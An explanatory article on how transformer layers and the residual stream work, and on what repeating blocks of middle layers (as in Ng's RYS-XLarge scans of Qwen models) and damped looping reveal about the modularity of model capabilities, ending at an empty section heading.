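# Repeating layers in transformers and the modularity of their capabilities

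## Layers, the residual stream and what modularity means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time by sending a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The layers come in a fixed order, each has its own weights, and each normally runs once per token. But some trained models score higher on benchmarks when a stretch of their middle layers runs twice, with no change to the weights. This result bears on an older question about whether an ability such as arithmetic depends on its own part of the model, or whether many layers each slightly improve the same running estimate. Experiments of this kind may not be able to distinguish between the two.

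### From token to prediction

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model first replaces each token with a row of its embedding matrix, which is a list of d numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096. Each token has a vector of this size at every depth of the model, called its hidden state. The example follows the hidden state of the last token, "is", because the model predicts the next token from that position. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole text.

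Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head assigns a weight to every position up to the present one, forms a weighted sum of the (linearly transformed) hidden states at those positions, and adds the result to the hidden state of "is". This is how information about "France" reaches the end of the sentence. The feed-forward step then treats each position by itself. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get the inputs of a larger set of neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers, and adds those as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps in essentially this form:

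x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

The pair together makes one layer. A run of consecutive layers makes a block, although many papers use that word for a single layer. If f stands for everything that a layer adds, the layer update is simply that x becomes x + f(x), or, with the layers numbered from 0,

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + fₙ(xₙ).

Current models also rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each step, but only in the copy that enters the step. The x in front of the plus sign keeps its size.

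After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "Paris" gets most of the probability, the model will probably output it, append it to the text and run the stack again to predict the next token.

Because every step only adds to the hidden state, the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus all the additions so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to another. A layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads clear information this way.

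### Why a late hidden state fits an early layer

In a transformer, unlike in an ordinary program, one can expect to feed the output of layer 60 back into layer 10, because each layer updates its input x to x + f(x).

Every transformer layer takes in d numbers and puts out d numbers, so any layer accepts any hidden state. This is not true of residual networks in general. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) contrasts the transformer with the original ResNet, an image network whose shortcut connections change the coordinates at intervals to shrink the vector. The transformer's stream keeps one set of coordinates from embedding to unembedding. One can check this by treating a hidden state from the middle of the stack as if it had come out of the last layer. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes this projection, which multiplies the state from any layer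 by the embedding matrix to get a score for every token. The coordinates are shared only within one model. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and all the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share coordinates.

The additive form gives a further reason. Take a nine-layer model and send the output of layer 6 back into layer 2. The vector that arrives is

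x₇ = x₂ + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₄(x₄) + f₅(x₅) + f₆(x₆).

The second time layer 2 runs, it therefore receives what it received the first time, plus five additions. If those additions are small compared with x₂, or lie mostly in directions that layer 2 does not respond to, its output will be close to what it was before. The rescaling before each step also helps, because it returns a state that has grown longer to the standard size before layer 2 processes it.

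The second pass may still do no good. As Ng (2026) points out in the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy*, training fits layer 10 to the output of layer 9 and never gives it the output of layer 60. Layers can also use the stream in different ways. The stream has thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that a layer can place information for one later layer in a subspace that others ignore. An early layer might then receive a lot of information that it can't use or that it damages. The update rule guarantees that the computation runs, but only experiments can show whether the result is better, worse or gibberish. The result also depends on which layers are repeated, since the middle of the stack behaves differently from its ends.

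### The (i, j) notation and the price of a second pass

Ng describes each experiment by a pair of numbers. The pair (i, j) means that the model runs layers 0 to j−1, jumps back to layer i, and runs from there to the end. Layers i to j−1 therefore run twice. For the nine-layer model, with layers 0 to 8, the pair (2, 7) gives this path:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

Layers 2 to 6 run twice and layers 0, 1, 7 and 8 run once, which makes fourteen layer executions instead of nine. The number j is the first layer after the repeated block, so (45, 52) repeats the seven layers 45 to 51 but not layer 52. A model with N layers has N(N+1)/2 such pairs, which is 45 for the nine-layer model and 3,240 for one with 80 layers.

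The only unfamiliar junction in the path is the jump from layer 6 back to layer 2. Everywhere else, each layer follows its usual predecessor. The jump still affects later layers, because layer 7 now receives a sum with ten changes from the repeated block instead of the usual five. Each f is non-linear and acts on a different input the second time, so the second pass does not simply double what the first pass added.

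Repeating layers takes more time and memory. Fourteen layer executions instead of nine means 56% more computation in the layers, though for (45, 52) in an 80-layer model the increase is from 80 to 87, or just under 9%. For each token, attention computes a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. Models store the keys and values for every layer in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The hidden states are different on the second pass, so the keys and values are too, and the repeated layers need a second set of cache entries.

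A second pass need not use extra memory for weights. Ng implemented the repeated layers as pointers to the originals, so the graphics card held each layer only once. Saving the copies as separate layers produces a larger file, and a 72-billion-parameter model may then be labelled a 78-billion one even though it contains no new weight values. *Looped Transformers*, an online primer, distinguishes parameters, which are what the model can store, from computation, which is how much processing it does on a given input. Adding a layer to a standard transformer increases both, while repeating a layer increases only computation. A claim that a repeated model beats another "of the same size" is therefore incomplete until the reader knows whether "size" refers to parameters or computation.

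### Three tests of modularity

The word "module" has a strict use and a looser one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) traces the current debate to Jerry Fodor's 1983 book and reports that evolutionary psychologists have since adopted a less strict conception than his. The most useful version for experiments on layers comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Sternberg (1999) proposes to call two parts of a process modular if each can be changed by some factor that leaves the other unchanged. Modularity in this sense is a matter of degree, and one can test it by intervening. It divides into three tests, and a model may pass some and fail others. Below, Δ(A, b) is the change in the score on task A when an experimenter repeats, skips or damages part b.

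**Localisation** requires that the capability depend on some layers more than on others. Formally, Δ(A, b) must vary with b by more than the measurement noise. This is the weakest test. If arithmetic, social inference and translation all depended on the same ten middle layers, each would be localised even though none had layers of its own.

**Dissociation** compares effects on two tasks. In a single dissociation, an intervention changes performance on task A but not task B. This may only mean that B is easier, or that the model already answers nearly every B question correctly and has no room to improve. A double dissociation adds a second intervention that changes B but not A, which rules out the explanation that one task is merely more fragile than the other. In the classic example from neurology, patients with damage to Broca's area could understand language but hardly produce it, while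 patients with damage to Wernicke's area produced fluent but jumbled speech and could not understand language.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this test to neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers (86 + 15 and 86 + 16, say) and used them to estimate which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' values with the values from the other problem in the pair and measured accuracy on all the remaining tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different ones. Changing language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than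 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Changing formal-reasoning neurons reduced it by 32.0% on other formal-reasoning tasks and by 3.0% elsewhere. This is a double dissociation in all but the strictest sense, since the cross-domain effects are small but not zero.

In the same models, the important neurons for each of the four domains are concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, and only the language neurons also have a substantial presence in early layers. Repeating a layer runs every neuron in it again, so a model could be modular at the level of individual neurons and still show no dissociation between domains when its layers are repeated.

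A double dissociation does not quite prove that a network has separable components. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without them. The result also depends on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares the circuits, or sets of components, that models use for grammatical tasks with those they use for tasks such as reasoning. It finds a dissociation when it tests whether the circuit for one task can perform another, but not when it measures how much the circuits overlap. The circuits for grammatical tasks overlap no more than usual even with one another.

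**Composition** concerns two interventions at once. If repeating block b helps and repeating block c helps, then doing both should help more than either alone. Were the two parts fully independent, the gains would add:

Δ(A, b and c) = Δ(A, b) + Δ(A, c).

*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* includes a related test among its examples, the additive-factor method for reaction times. If two factors slow down different stages of a task, the delays should add. Gains in benchmark scores can't be expected to add exactly, because a model at 90% cannot gain 15 points twice, but the joint gain should not vanish. If it does, the two blocks may have been supplying the same thing, perhaps just extra computation of any kind, or the second change may have damaged the hidden states that the first relied on.

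A gain on one task passes none of these tests. Suppose (2, 7) raises an arithmetic score from 60 to 66. If (1, 6) and (3, 8) would have done the same, nothing has been localised. If every other score also rose by six points, there is no dissociation. And with only one change, there is nothing to compose. The gain shows only that the model still works with the second pass and that something in that pass helps with arithmetic.

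### The benchmarks

Eight benchmarks recur in the experiments. Six of them (all but GSM8K and EQ-Bench) made up the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face. Ng submitted a model with repeated layers to this leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Content |
|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems; the leaderboard used only level 5, the hardest |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic |
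| BBH | BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks on which earlier models did worse than people |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries, with questions that need several steps of inference |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects, with up to ten options each |
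| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format |
| EQ-Bench | Social scenes after which the model estimates, in numbers, how strongly a character feels certain emotions |

Sternberg's argument is simplest with what he calls pure measures, each of which reflects only one part of a process. None of these eight measures is pure. A MATH score, for example, depends on reading the problem, recalling a theorem, calculating, and writing the answer in a form the scoring program accepts, and a second pass through some block could improve any of the four.

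## Scanning a model for blocks worth repeating

Hobbyists were running transformer layers out of order before anyone searched systematically for the best place to do it. The example that caught Ng's attention was Goliath-120b, which appeared on Hugging Face in November 2023. Its maker, alpindale, in *Goliath 120B*, began with Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tunes of Llama-2 70B (that is, two copies of the same model that other people had trained further in different ways). Each has 80 layers. Alpindale cut overlapping ranges out of the two models and stacked them in alternation:

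Xwin 0–16, Euryale 8–24, Xwin 17–32, Euryale 25–40, Xwin 33–48, Euryale 41–56, Xwin 49–64, Euryale 57–72, Xwin 65–80

If each range excludes its upper number, as in the (i, j) notation, the model has 137 layers, which is consistent with the 118 billion parameters listed on Hugging Face. The output of Xwin's layer 15 goes into Euryale's layer 8, and seven more backward jumps follow. The model therefore runs most layer positions twice, once with each parent's weights.

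Goliath's second pass at a given depth uses the other model's weights, so no layer is repeated exactly. But both sets of weights derive from the same original model, which is probably why each model could use the other's hidden states. Alpindale's page gives no benchmark scores. Ng tried the model informally and thought it was decent but not a breakthrough. He was struck that it worked at all, since at eight junctions a layer received the output of a later one.

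Ng got a second clue in the same period from Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. Capable models could take a question in Base64 and answer it correctly in Base64. He guessed that the early layers translate any input format into a common internal form, the middle layers reason, and the late layers translate back. If so, extra passes through the middle layers might improve a model's answers without teaching it anything new. The success of his search would not by itself confirm this explanation.

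### Copying layers and then training them

A South Korean company, Upstage AI, arrived at a similar layer path for a different purpose. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, wanted a cheap way to make a larger model out of a smaller one. They took the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, made a copy, removed the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, and joined the two. With n layers to start with and m removed from each copy, the new model has

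s = 2(n − m)

layers, here 2 × (32 − 8) = 48. The path runs through layers 0 to 23 and then 8 to 31, which in Ng's notation is (8, 24). Sixteen layers run twice, and the stack is 50% longer.

Removing layers reduces the mismatch where the two copies join. Stacking two full copies would send the output of layer 31 into layer 0, the largest mismatch possible. Removing eight layers from each side of the junction sends the output of layer 23 into layer 8 instead. Kim and colleagues expected further training to repair this smaller mismatch more easily.

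Joining the copies dropped the model's performance below Mistral's, but it recovered quickly once training resumed on ordinary text. The finished SOLAR 10.7B averaged 66.04 on the six tests that the Open LLM Leaderboard used at the time, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B, and scored 55.50 on GSM8K against 37.83. By then the two copies of each repeated layer had different weights and the model had seen more text, so these gains cannot be credited to the layer path alone. The averages are also not comparable with later ones from the same leaderboard. Hugging Face replaced the six tests with harder ones, partly because, as *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports, test answers had leaked into training data.

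*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar enlargement of an 8-billion-parameter model, but the enlarged model scored about as well as the original before any further training. To choose which layers to repeat, the developers measured how much each layer changed the hidden state, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They duplicated the 7th to 29th layers, where the change was small, to reach 48 layers. Kim and colleagues had chosen their block mainly by the size of model their hardware could handle. The two projects used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the choice of block matters a good deal. Ng decided to try every possible block.

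### The scan of Qwen2-72B

Ng mainly studied Qwen2-72B, whose 80 layers give 3,241 configurations, including the unmodified baseline. Running the six leaderboard benchmarks on a single configuration would have taken days, so Ng needed a much shorter test that was still somewhat predictive of general ability.

He first had the model write poems and stories and asked another model to grade them. This failed because each configuration had to produce hundreds of tokens and the grader then had to read them all. He concluded that a useful test needed answers of only a few tokens and a score that a program could calculate. He also wanted two tests with little in common, because he reasoned that if repeating a block improved both scores, the gain was unlikely to come from a quirk of either test.

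The first test consists of 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247. The model must give the nearest whole number immediately, with no written working and no calculator. (The answer is 4,200.) Few models get such questions exactly right, and on 16 questions a right-or-wrong mark allows only 17 different scores, so thousands of configurations would have tied. Ng gave partial credit instead:

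score = (1 − |a − e| / max(a, e)) × (1 − p/L)

Here a is the correct answer and e is the model's answer. If their lengths differ, the program first adds zeros to the end of the shorter number until they match; p is the number of zeros added and L is the length of the longer number. Suppose the correct answer is 4302459 and the model stops one digit early, at 430245. After padding, the two numbers are almost equal, so the first factor is close to 1. The second factor is 1 − 1/7, so the score is about 0.86. A model that writes 123356789 for 123456789 has the right number of digits and scores more than 0.999.

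This rule distinguishes well between configurations, but the score is not a percentage of correct answers. A wrong guess of 4,100 for the cube root above still earns 0.976. Most of the score depends on getting the length and leading digits right, so a higher score could mean that the model calculates better or only that it drops fewer digits.

For the second test he took 16 of EQ-Bench's social scenarios, where the answer is again just a few numbers.

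For each pair (i, j), Ng's program set up the new layer path, ran both tests, and recorded how much each score changed from the baseline. It added the two changes to get the configuration's overall result. Ng used two RTX 4090 gaming graphics cards and quantised the model (stored its weights at lower precision) to make it fit. Each configuration took a few minutes, and at three minutes each the whole scan would take about a week. Because the scan involved no training, it needed far less memory than even a modest fine-tune of the same model.

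Ng plotted the results as a grid with i down the side and j along the top, red for a gain and blue for a loss. Points along the diagonal represent repeating one layer, points further from it represent repeating longer blocks, and the top right corner represents running the entire stack twice. Gains in arithmetic covered a broad area of the grid, while those on EQ-Bench formed smaller patches. Repeating only the first few layers made arithmetic worse. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports that duplicating the initial layers often helps, but that study duplicated only the attention step and tested other tasks, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

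The seven-layer block (45, 52) gave the best overall result. Ng chose it from thousands of blocks using only 32 questions, so some of its apparent advantage on those questions was probably luck. Its performance on benchmarks not used in the search was a more informative test.

### Six leaderboard scores, in points

For his leaderboard submission, Ng repeated the block in calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, MaziyarPanahi's fine-tune of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rather than in the plain model. He named the result RYS-XLarge, for "Repeat Your Self". It should therefore be compared with that fine-tune, whose scores *calme 2.1 qwen2 72b* lists. In *Adding Evaluation Results*, the leaderboard's automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, posted the same figures for RYS-XLarge as Ng did.

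| Benchmark | calme-2.1 | RYS-XLarge | Change in points | Change as Ng reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH, level 5 | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

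The percentages in the last column are relative to the old score. MuSR rose 3.57 points, from 20.15 to 23.72, which is a 17.72% increase. Reading "+17.72%" as percentage points would overstate the gain fivefold. The same calculation reproduces every other percentage in the column. The average rose by 1.14 points, nearly all of it from MuSR and MATH.

The leaderboard rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. On a test with four options per question, such as GPQA, guessing gets 25% right, so one leaderboard point equals only three quarters of a percentage point in accuracy. RYS-XLarge gained 0.45 points on GPQA, so its accuracy rose by about a third of a percentage point.

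MaziyarPanahi made a second fine-tune, calme-2.2, using the same procedure with some different settings and a longer training run. It scores 41.16 on MATH, 5.1 points above the first fine-tune, and 16.52 on MuSR, 3.6 points below it. Repeating seven layers changed the MATH and MuSR scores by no more than this routine variation in training did. However, repetition raised the average score by 1.14 points without any training, while the averages of the two fine-tunes differ by only 0.2 points.

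Five of the six scores went up and IFEval went down. When Ng announced the work on Hacker News as dnhkng, in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, he claimed that all the leaderboard's benchmarks improved, but his own table shows the drop in IFEval. Ng had chosen the block using tests of mental arithmetic and emotion estimation. Surprisingly, repeating it raised scores on competition mathematics and murder mysteries, in a fine-tune that he may never have scanned. The model's average score put it first on the leaderboard.

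Other people then trained RYS-XLarge further. According to Ng, the top four models on the leaderboard in early 2026 all descend from it, with averages from 50.77 to 52.08. Their scores are limited evidence for repetition, because the six to seven points they gained over RYS-XLarge came from the further training. Measuring what the seven extra layers contributed would require giving the ordinary 80-layer model the same training and comparing the results. Ng also says that some entrants were clearly training on the test questions by the end, although he does not name any.

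### Combining blocks in Qwen3.5-27B

Ng developed RYS-XLarge in 2024 but did not publish the method until March 2026. In a second post that month, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) asked whether the effect was specific to Qwen2-72B. He scanned Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and much smaller model, using the same kind of test with 16 arithmetic questions and 16 EQ-Bench scenarios. The model has 64 layers and therefore 2,080 possible blocks. Here the scores run from 0 to 1.

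The best single block was (24, 35), which repeats eleven layers and makes the stack 17% longer. It raised the arithmetic score by 0.1203 and the EQ-Bench score by 0.0900, for a total of 0.2104 (the discrepancy is due to rounding). The best block for EQ-Bench alone was (29, 34), which repeats five layers. It raised the EQ-Bench score by 0.0975 and the arithmetic score by 0.0644.

The arithmetic test had almost no room left for improvement. Ng gives the unmodified model's score as 0.8763 in a separate sweep on the same questions, where he repeated single layers up to eight times. If that baseline also holds for the scan, (24, 35) raises the score to about 0.997 out of 1. No combination of blocks could then score much higher on these 16 questions, even if it would help on harder ones.

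Ng next tried combinations of blocks. The 2,080 blocks form more than four million ordered pairs, far too many to run, so he used beam search. Starting from the best single blocks, his program tried adding another block to each, kept the 24 best results, extended those, and so on. It could use the same block more than once, and it rejected any combination with more than 56 extra layers. The search measured 3,024 candidates before reaching its 14-hour limit.

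| Configuration | Extra layers | Arithmetic | EQ-Bench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 35) | 11 | +0.1203 | +0.0900 | +0.2104 |
| (28, 34) and (43, 45) | 8 | +0.0978 | +0.1232 | +0.2210 |
| (9, 20), (24, 35), (39, 45) and (43, 46) | 31 | +0.1122 | +0.1275 | +0.2397 |

The pair in the second row scores slightly higher than the best single block and adds three fewer layers. The four blocks in the third row have the highest total, but they make the stack 48% longer. One of the four is (24, 35). Repeating the other three as well adds twenty more layers, raises the total by 0.0293, and slightly lowers the arithmetic score.

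This is a poor result on the test of composition, in which the gains from independent parts should roughly add. But it is not clear-cut, because the ceiling on the arithmetic test would have hidden some of any additional gain, and Ng does not give separate results for the three added blocks. He concludes that blocks interact and that each further block improves performance less than the one before.

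Beam search discards combinations whose first steps look unpromising. To search more widely, Ng trained a surrogate model that predicts a configuration's score from its description, without running the configuration. The description includes which layers repeat, how often, and where the blocks begin and end. He used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. He trained it on 4,411 of the 4,643 configurations he had measured in earlier searches and kept the other 232 to check its predictions.

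The surrogate only had to put configurations in the right order, so Ng checked it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and true orders agree completely. The correlation was 0.944 for EQ-Bench, 0.788 for arithmetic and 0.933 for the two combined. He then used the surrogate to score two million new configurations, of which 430,464 passed his limits on size and plausibility. He measured the 100 it ranked highest.

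The candidates were somewhat disappointing. The top one that Ng describes repeats three separate layers (19, 43 and 51) and gained 0.1152 in total, about half as much as (24, 35), though with three extra layers instead of eleven. This can happen despite the high correlations. The 232 check configurations came from the same searches as the training data, and a model that ranks those correctly may still misjudge unfamiliar combinations. It may also rank configurations accurately over the whole range but not among the very best, where a search needs accuracy.

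### Re-measuring 397 configurations

Until then, every result for Qwen3.5-27B had come from the same 32 questions that guided the search. Ng assembled a larger validation set of 120 arithmetic questions (60 square roots, 30 multiplications and 30 cube roots) and 139 EQ-Bench scenarios. The original arithmetic questions had leaned heavily towards cube roots. He took the 100 best configurations each from the full scan, the beam search and the surrogate, added 97 that repeated a single layer, and remeasured all 397 on the new set.

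To compare them, Ng looked for the Pareto frontier of size and performance. A configuration is on the frontier if no other is both smaller and better, so the frontier lists the best available result at each price. It had four members:

| Block | Layers that run twice | Increase in layers | Arithmetic | EQ-Bench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 34) | 33 | 1.6% | +0.0179 | +0.0945 | +0.1124 |
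| (31, 34) | 31–33 | 4.7% | +0.0207 | +0.0972 | +0.1179 |
| (30, 35) | 30–34 | 7.8% | +0.0279 | +0.0979 | +0.1257 |
| (26, 34) | 26–33 | 12.5% | +0.0279 | +0.1009 | +0.1288 |

All four are single unbroken blocks that include layer 33. None of the beam search's combinations or the surrogate's suggestions made the list. For this model, at least, a scan of single blocks would have found all four without the more elaborate searches.

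The earlier winner, (24, 35), is also missing from the frontier. It is larger than (26, 34), so any total above 0.1288 would have put it there. Its total was evidently no higher than that, although it had scored 0.2104 in the search. The same applies to the four-block combination that had scored 0.2397. Some decline is to be expected when the best of thousands of candidates is tested on new questions, but these questions also had a different mix of arithmetic, and Ng's figures do not separate the two causes.

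Most of the decline seems to be in arithmetic. The blocks (29, 34) and (30, 35) share four of their five layers. Their EQ-Bench gains were almost the same, 0.0975 for the first in the search and 0.0979 for the second on the validation set, while their arithmetic gains were 0.0644 and 0.0279. The comparison is only suggestive because the blocks differ, but it fits the rest of the table, where no arithmetic gain reaches 0.03. EQ-Bench makes up roughly four fifths of each total. Ng's total adds two scores that have no common unit, so a frontier based on arithmetic alone might contain quite different blocks.

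The entry that adds the least computation repeats only layer 33. It gives 87% of the total gain of the eight-layer block for an eighth of the extra computation, and the other seven layers add 0.0164. Ng interprets the table as evidence for a compact unit around layers 30 to 34 that performs a complete operation. But these results don't obviously fit the argument in his first post that repeating a single layer hardly ever helps and that only whole blocks work.

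Ng published all four configurations as ready-made models, in sizes S, M, L and XL. His public repository, *RYS*, contains the scanner, both sets of questions, the beam search and the surrogate, but not the records of his earlier runs. Outsiders can therefore repeat the procedure on any open model, but they cannot check the original Qwen2-72B scan entry by entry. At least one outsider has repeated the procedure on more modest hardware than Ng's. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* describes how a hobbyist with an RTX 3090 scanned all 667 configurations of a 36-layer model.

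## What a second pass does to the hidden state

Ng repeated blocks in the simplest way, with the second pass starting from the full output of the first and the layers after the block receiving the full output of the second. Other researchers tried this on smaller models in 2026 and found that it usually made the models worse. Most of the small gains they got came from limiting how far the extra passes could move the hidden state.

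### Adding changes or averaging them

It helps to treat the whole block as one function. Let x be the hidden state that enters layer i, and g(x) the hidden state that leaves layer j−1. An ordinary run computes g(x). Plain repetition, which is what Ng did, computes

g(g(x)).

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, propose a gentler operation, damped looping, which takes only a fraction of the change that each pass proposes. One damped pass is

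F(x) = x + (1/K)(g(x) − x),

and F^K(x) stands for K such passes in a row. With K = 2 the model takes half of each proposed change, with K = 4 a quarter. One can also mix the result with the block's ordinary output:

βg(x) + (1 − β)F^K(x).

Setting β to 1 gives back the unmodified model, and setting it to 0 gives damped looping alone.

A hidden state has thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the difference. Suppose that g moves its input halfway towards 2,

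g(x) = x + 0.5(2 − x),

and that the block receives x = 1. One pass gives 1.5. Plain repetition runs g again on 1.5 and gives 1.75. Damped looping with K = 2 first takes half of the proposed change of 0.5, which gives 1.25. From there g proposes a change of 0.375, and half of that brings the result to 1.4375. Mixing this equally with 1.5 gives 1.469.

| Operation | Result | Distance from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
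| One ordinary pass | 1.5 | 0 |
| Plain repetition | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Damped looping, K = 2 | 1.4375 | 0.0625 |
| Damped looping, K = 2, β = 0.5 | 1.469 | 0.031 |

The distance from 1.5 matters because the later layers learned to work with the output of a single pass. They never received 1.75 or 1.4375 in training, but 1.4375 is four times closer to the 1.5 they did receive.

Plain repetition adds the changes that the passes compute, so 0.5 and 0.25 give a total change of 0.75. Damped looping averages its changes, so 0.5 and 0.375 give a total of 0.4375. Mixing in the ordinary output gives the first change more weight, β + (1 − β)/K, while each later change has weight (1 − β)/K. For K = 2 and β = 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Because the weights always sum to one, the total change can't be larger than the largest single change, however many passes the model makes, whereas plain repetition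 has no such limit.

### One full step or several small ones

Chen and colleagues derive damped looping from Euler's method, the simplest way to approximate a path when a formula gives only the direction and speed of travel at each point. The method moves one step in a straight line, using the direction and speed at the current point, then recalculates both at the new point. Short steps follow a curved path more closely than long ones.

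Suppose the formula for the path is

dx/dt = g(x) − x.

An Euler step of size h moves x to x + h(g(x) − x). With h = 1 this equals g(x), so one ordinary pass through the block is one full Euler step from t = 0 to t = 1, where t measures progress along the path. Plain repetition takes a second full step and arrives at t = 2. Damped looping takes K steps of size 1/K, so it still arrives at t = 1 but follows the path more closely. For this reason, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) do not count a damped loop as added depth in *There Is No Free Loop*.

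In the example, the exact path is x(t) = 2 − e^(−t/2), which reaches 1.393 at t = 1. A single full step overshoots to 1.5 because it keeps the initial speed throughout, while the true path slows as it approaches 2. Two half steps give 1.4375 and four quarter steps give 1.414. The error roughly halves each time K doubles.

But the later layers were trained to work with 1.5, not 1.393. As Chen and colleagues recognise, those layers are adapted to the approximation that one pass produces. A more accurate solution therefore moves the hidden state away from the value used in training, and one purpose of β is to pull it back. The Euler argument gives a good reason to expect that damped looping will do little harm, but a weaker reason to expect it to improve on not looping.

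It is also unclear whether the hidden state really follows a smooth path. Any function g can be written as x plus the difference between g(x) and x, so the match with Euler's method is an algebraic identity, not a finding about transformers. Chen and colleagues also tried the midpoint, Heun and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods, which follow smooth paths much more accurately than Euler's. On Qwen3-1.7B, all three scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below damped looping when averaged over 16 tasks, slightly below the unmodified model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repeated block does not behave like a smooth path in practice. The Euler view is therefore more useful for understanding how they arrived at their operation than for describing what happens inside the model.

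### Interpolating with the ordinary state

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, let the block run at full strength and then average its output with saved hidden states. They call the hidden state at the loop boundary in an ordinary run h₀ and the output of the t-th loop step hₜ. After each step they form a weighted average, ĥₜ, and the next step starts from it:

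hₜ = g(ĥₜ₋₁).

They tried three sets of weights. The uniform rule gives every saved state the same weight:

ĥₜ = (h₀ + h₁ + … + hₜ)/(t + 1).

The moving-average rule keeps only the ordinary state and the newest one:

ĥₜ = ηh₀ + (1 − η)hₜ.

Auto-alignment takes the dot product of each saved state with the ordinary state, h₀, and applies a softmax to turn these scores into weights. States more aligned with h₀ get larger weights.

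If h₀ is the block's ordinary output, it equals 1.5 in the example. One extra pass gives 1.75, and the uniform average of the two is 1.625. That average is past 1.5, whereas damped looping stops short of 1.5. Both groups report small gains on many of their tests, which suggests that staying near the ordinary value matters more than which side of it the result falls on. The example isn't enough to establish this, because a real hidden state can move in thousands of directions.

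To test whether any small disturbance would work as well as the loop, Lys and colleagues replaced the loop's change to the hidden state with random noise of the same size. The noisy runs usually scored below the looped ones and often below the unmodified model. This is evidence that the direction of the change matters as well as its size, though most of the differences are smaller than the standard error of a single score.

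The design of the layers may also affect how well a model tolerates extra passes. Most current models rescale only the input to each attention or feed-forward step, but Gemma 2 also rescales the output, which limits the size of each addition to the hidden state. In the tests by Lys and colleagues, two Gemma 2 models responded more consistently to interpolated loops than Llama 3 8B, which doesn't rescale the output. The comparison covers only three models from two families, so other differences between them could also be responsible.

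Another way to avoid a large mismatch is to run each layer twice in a row. For layers 2 to 4, repeating the whole block gives the path 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, while repeating each layer gives 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, with no jump back. Chen and colleagues found this useful in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. When the whole block runs again, the router receives a slightly different hidden state and may pick other networks, so the second pass no longer refines the result of the first. They therefore repeat one layer at a time and reuse the router's choice from the first pass. On Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, this turned a loss of 1.45 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, into a gain of 0.51. But on Qwen1.5-MoE, another mixture-of-experts model, it turned a gain of 1.00 points on a different science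 test into a loss of 1.40.

### Why plain repetition usually degrades a model

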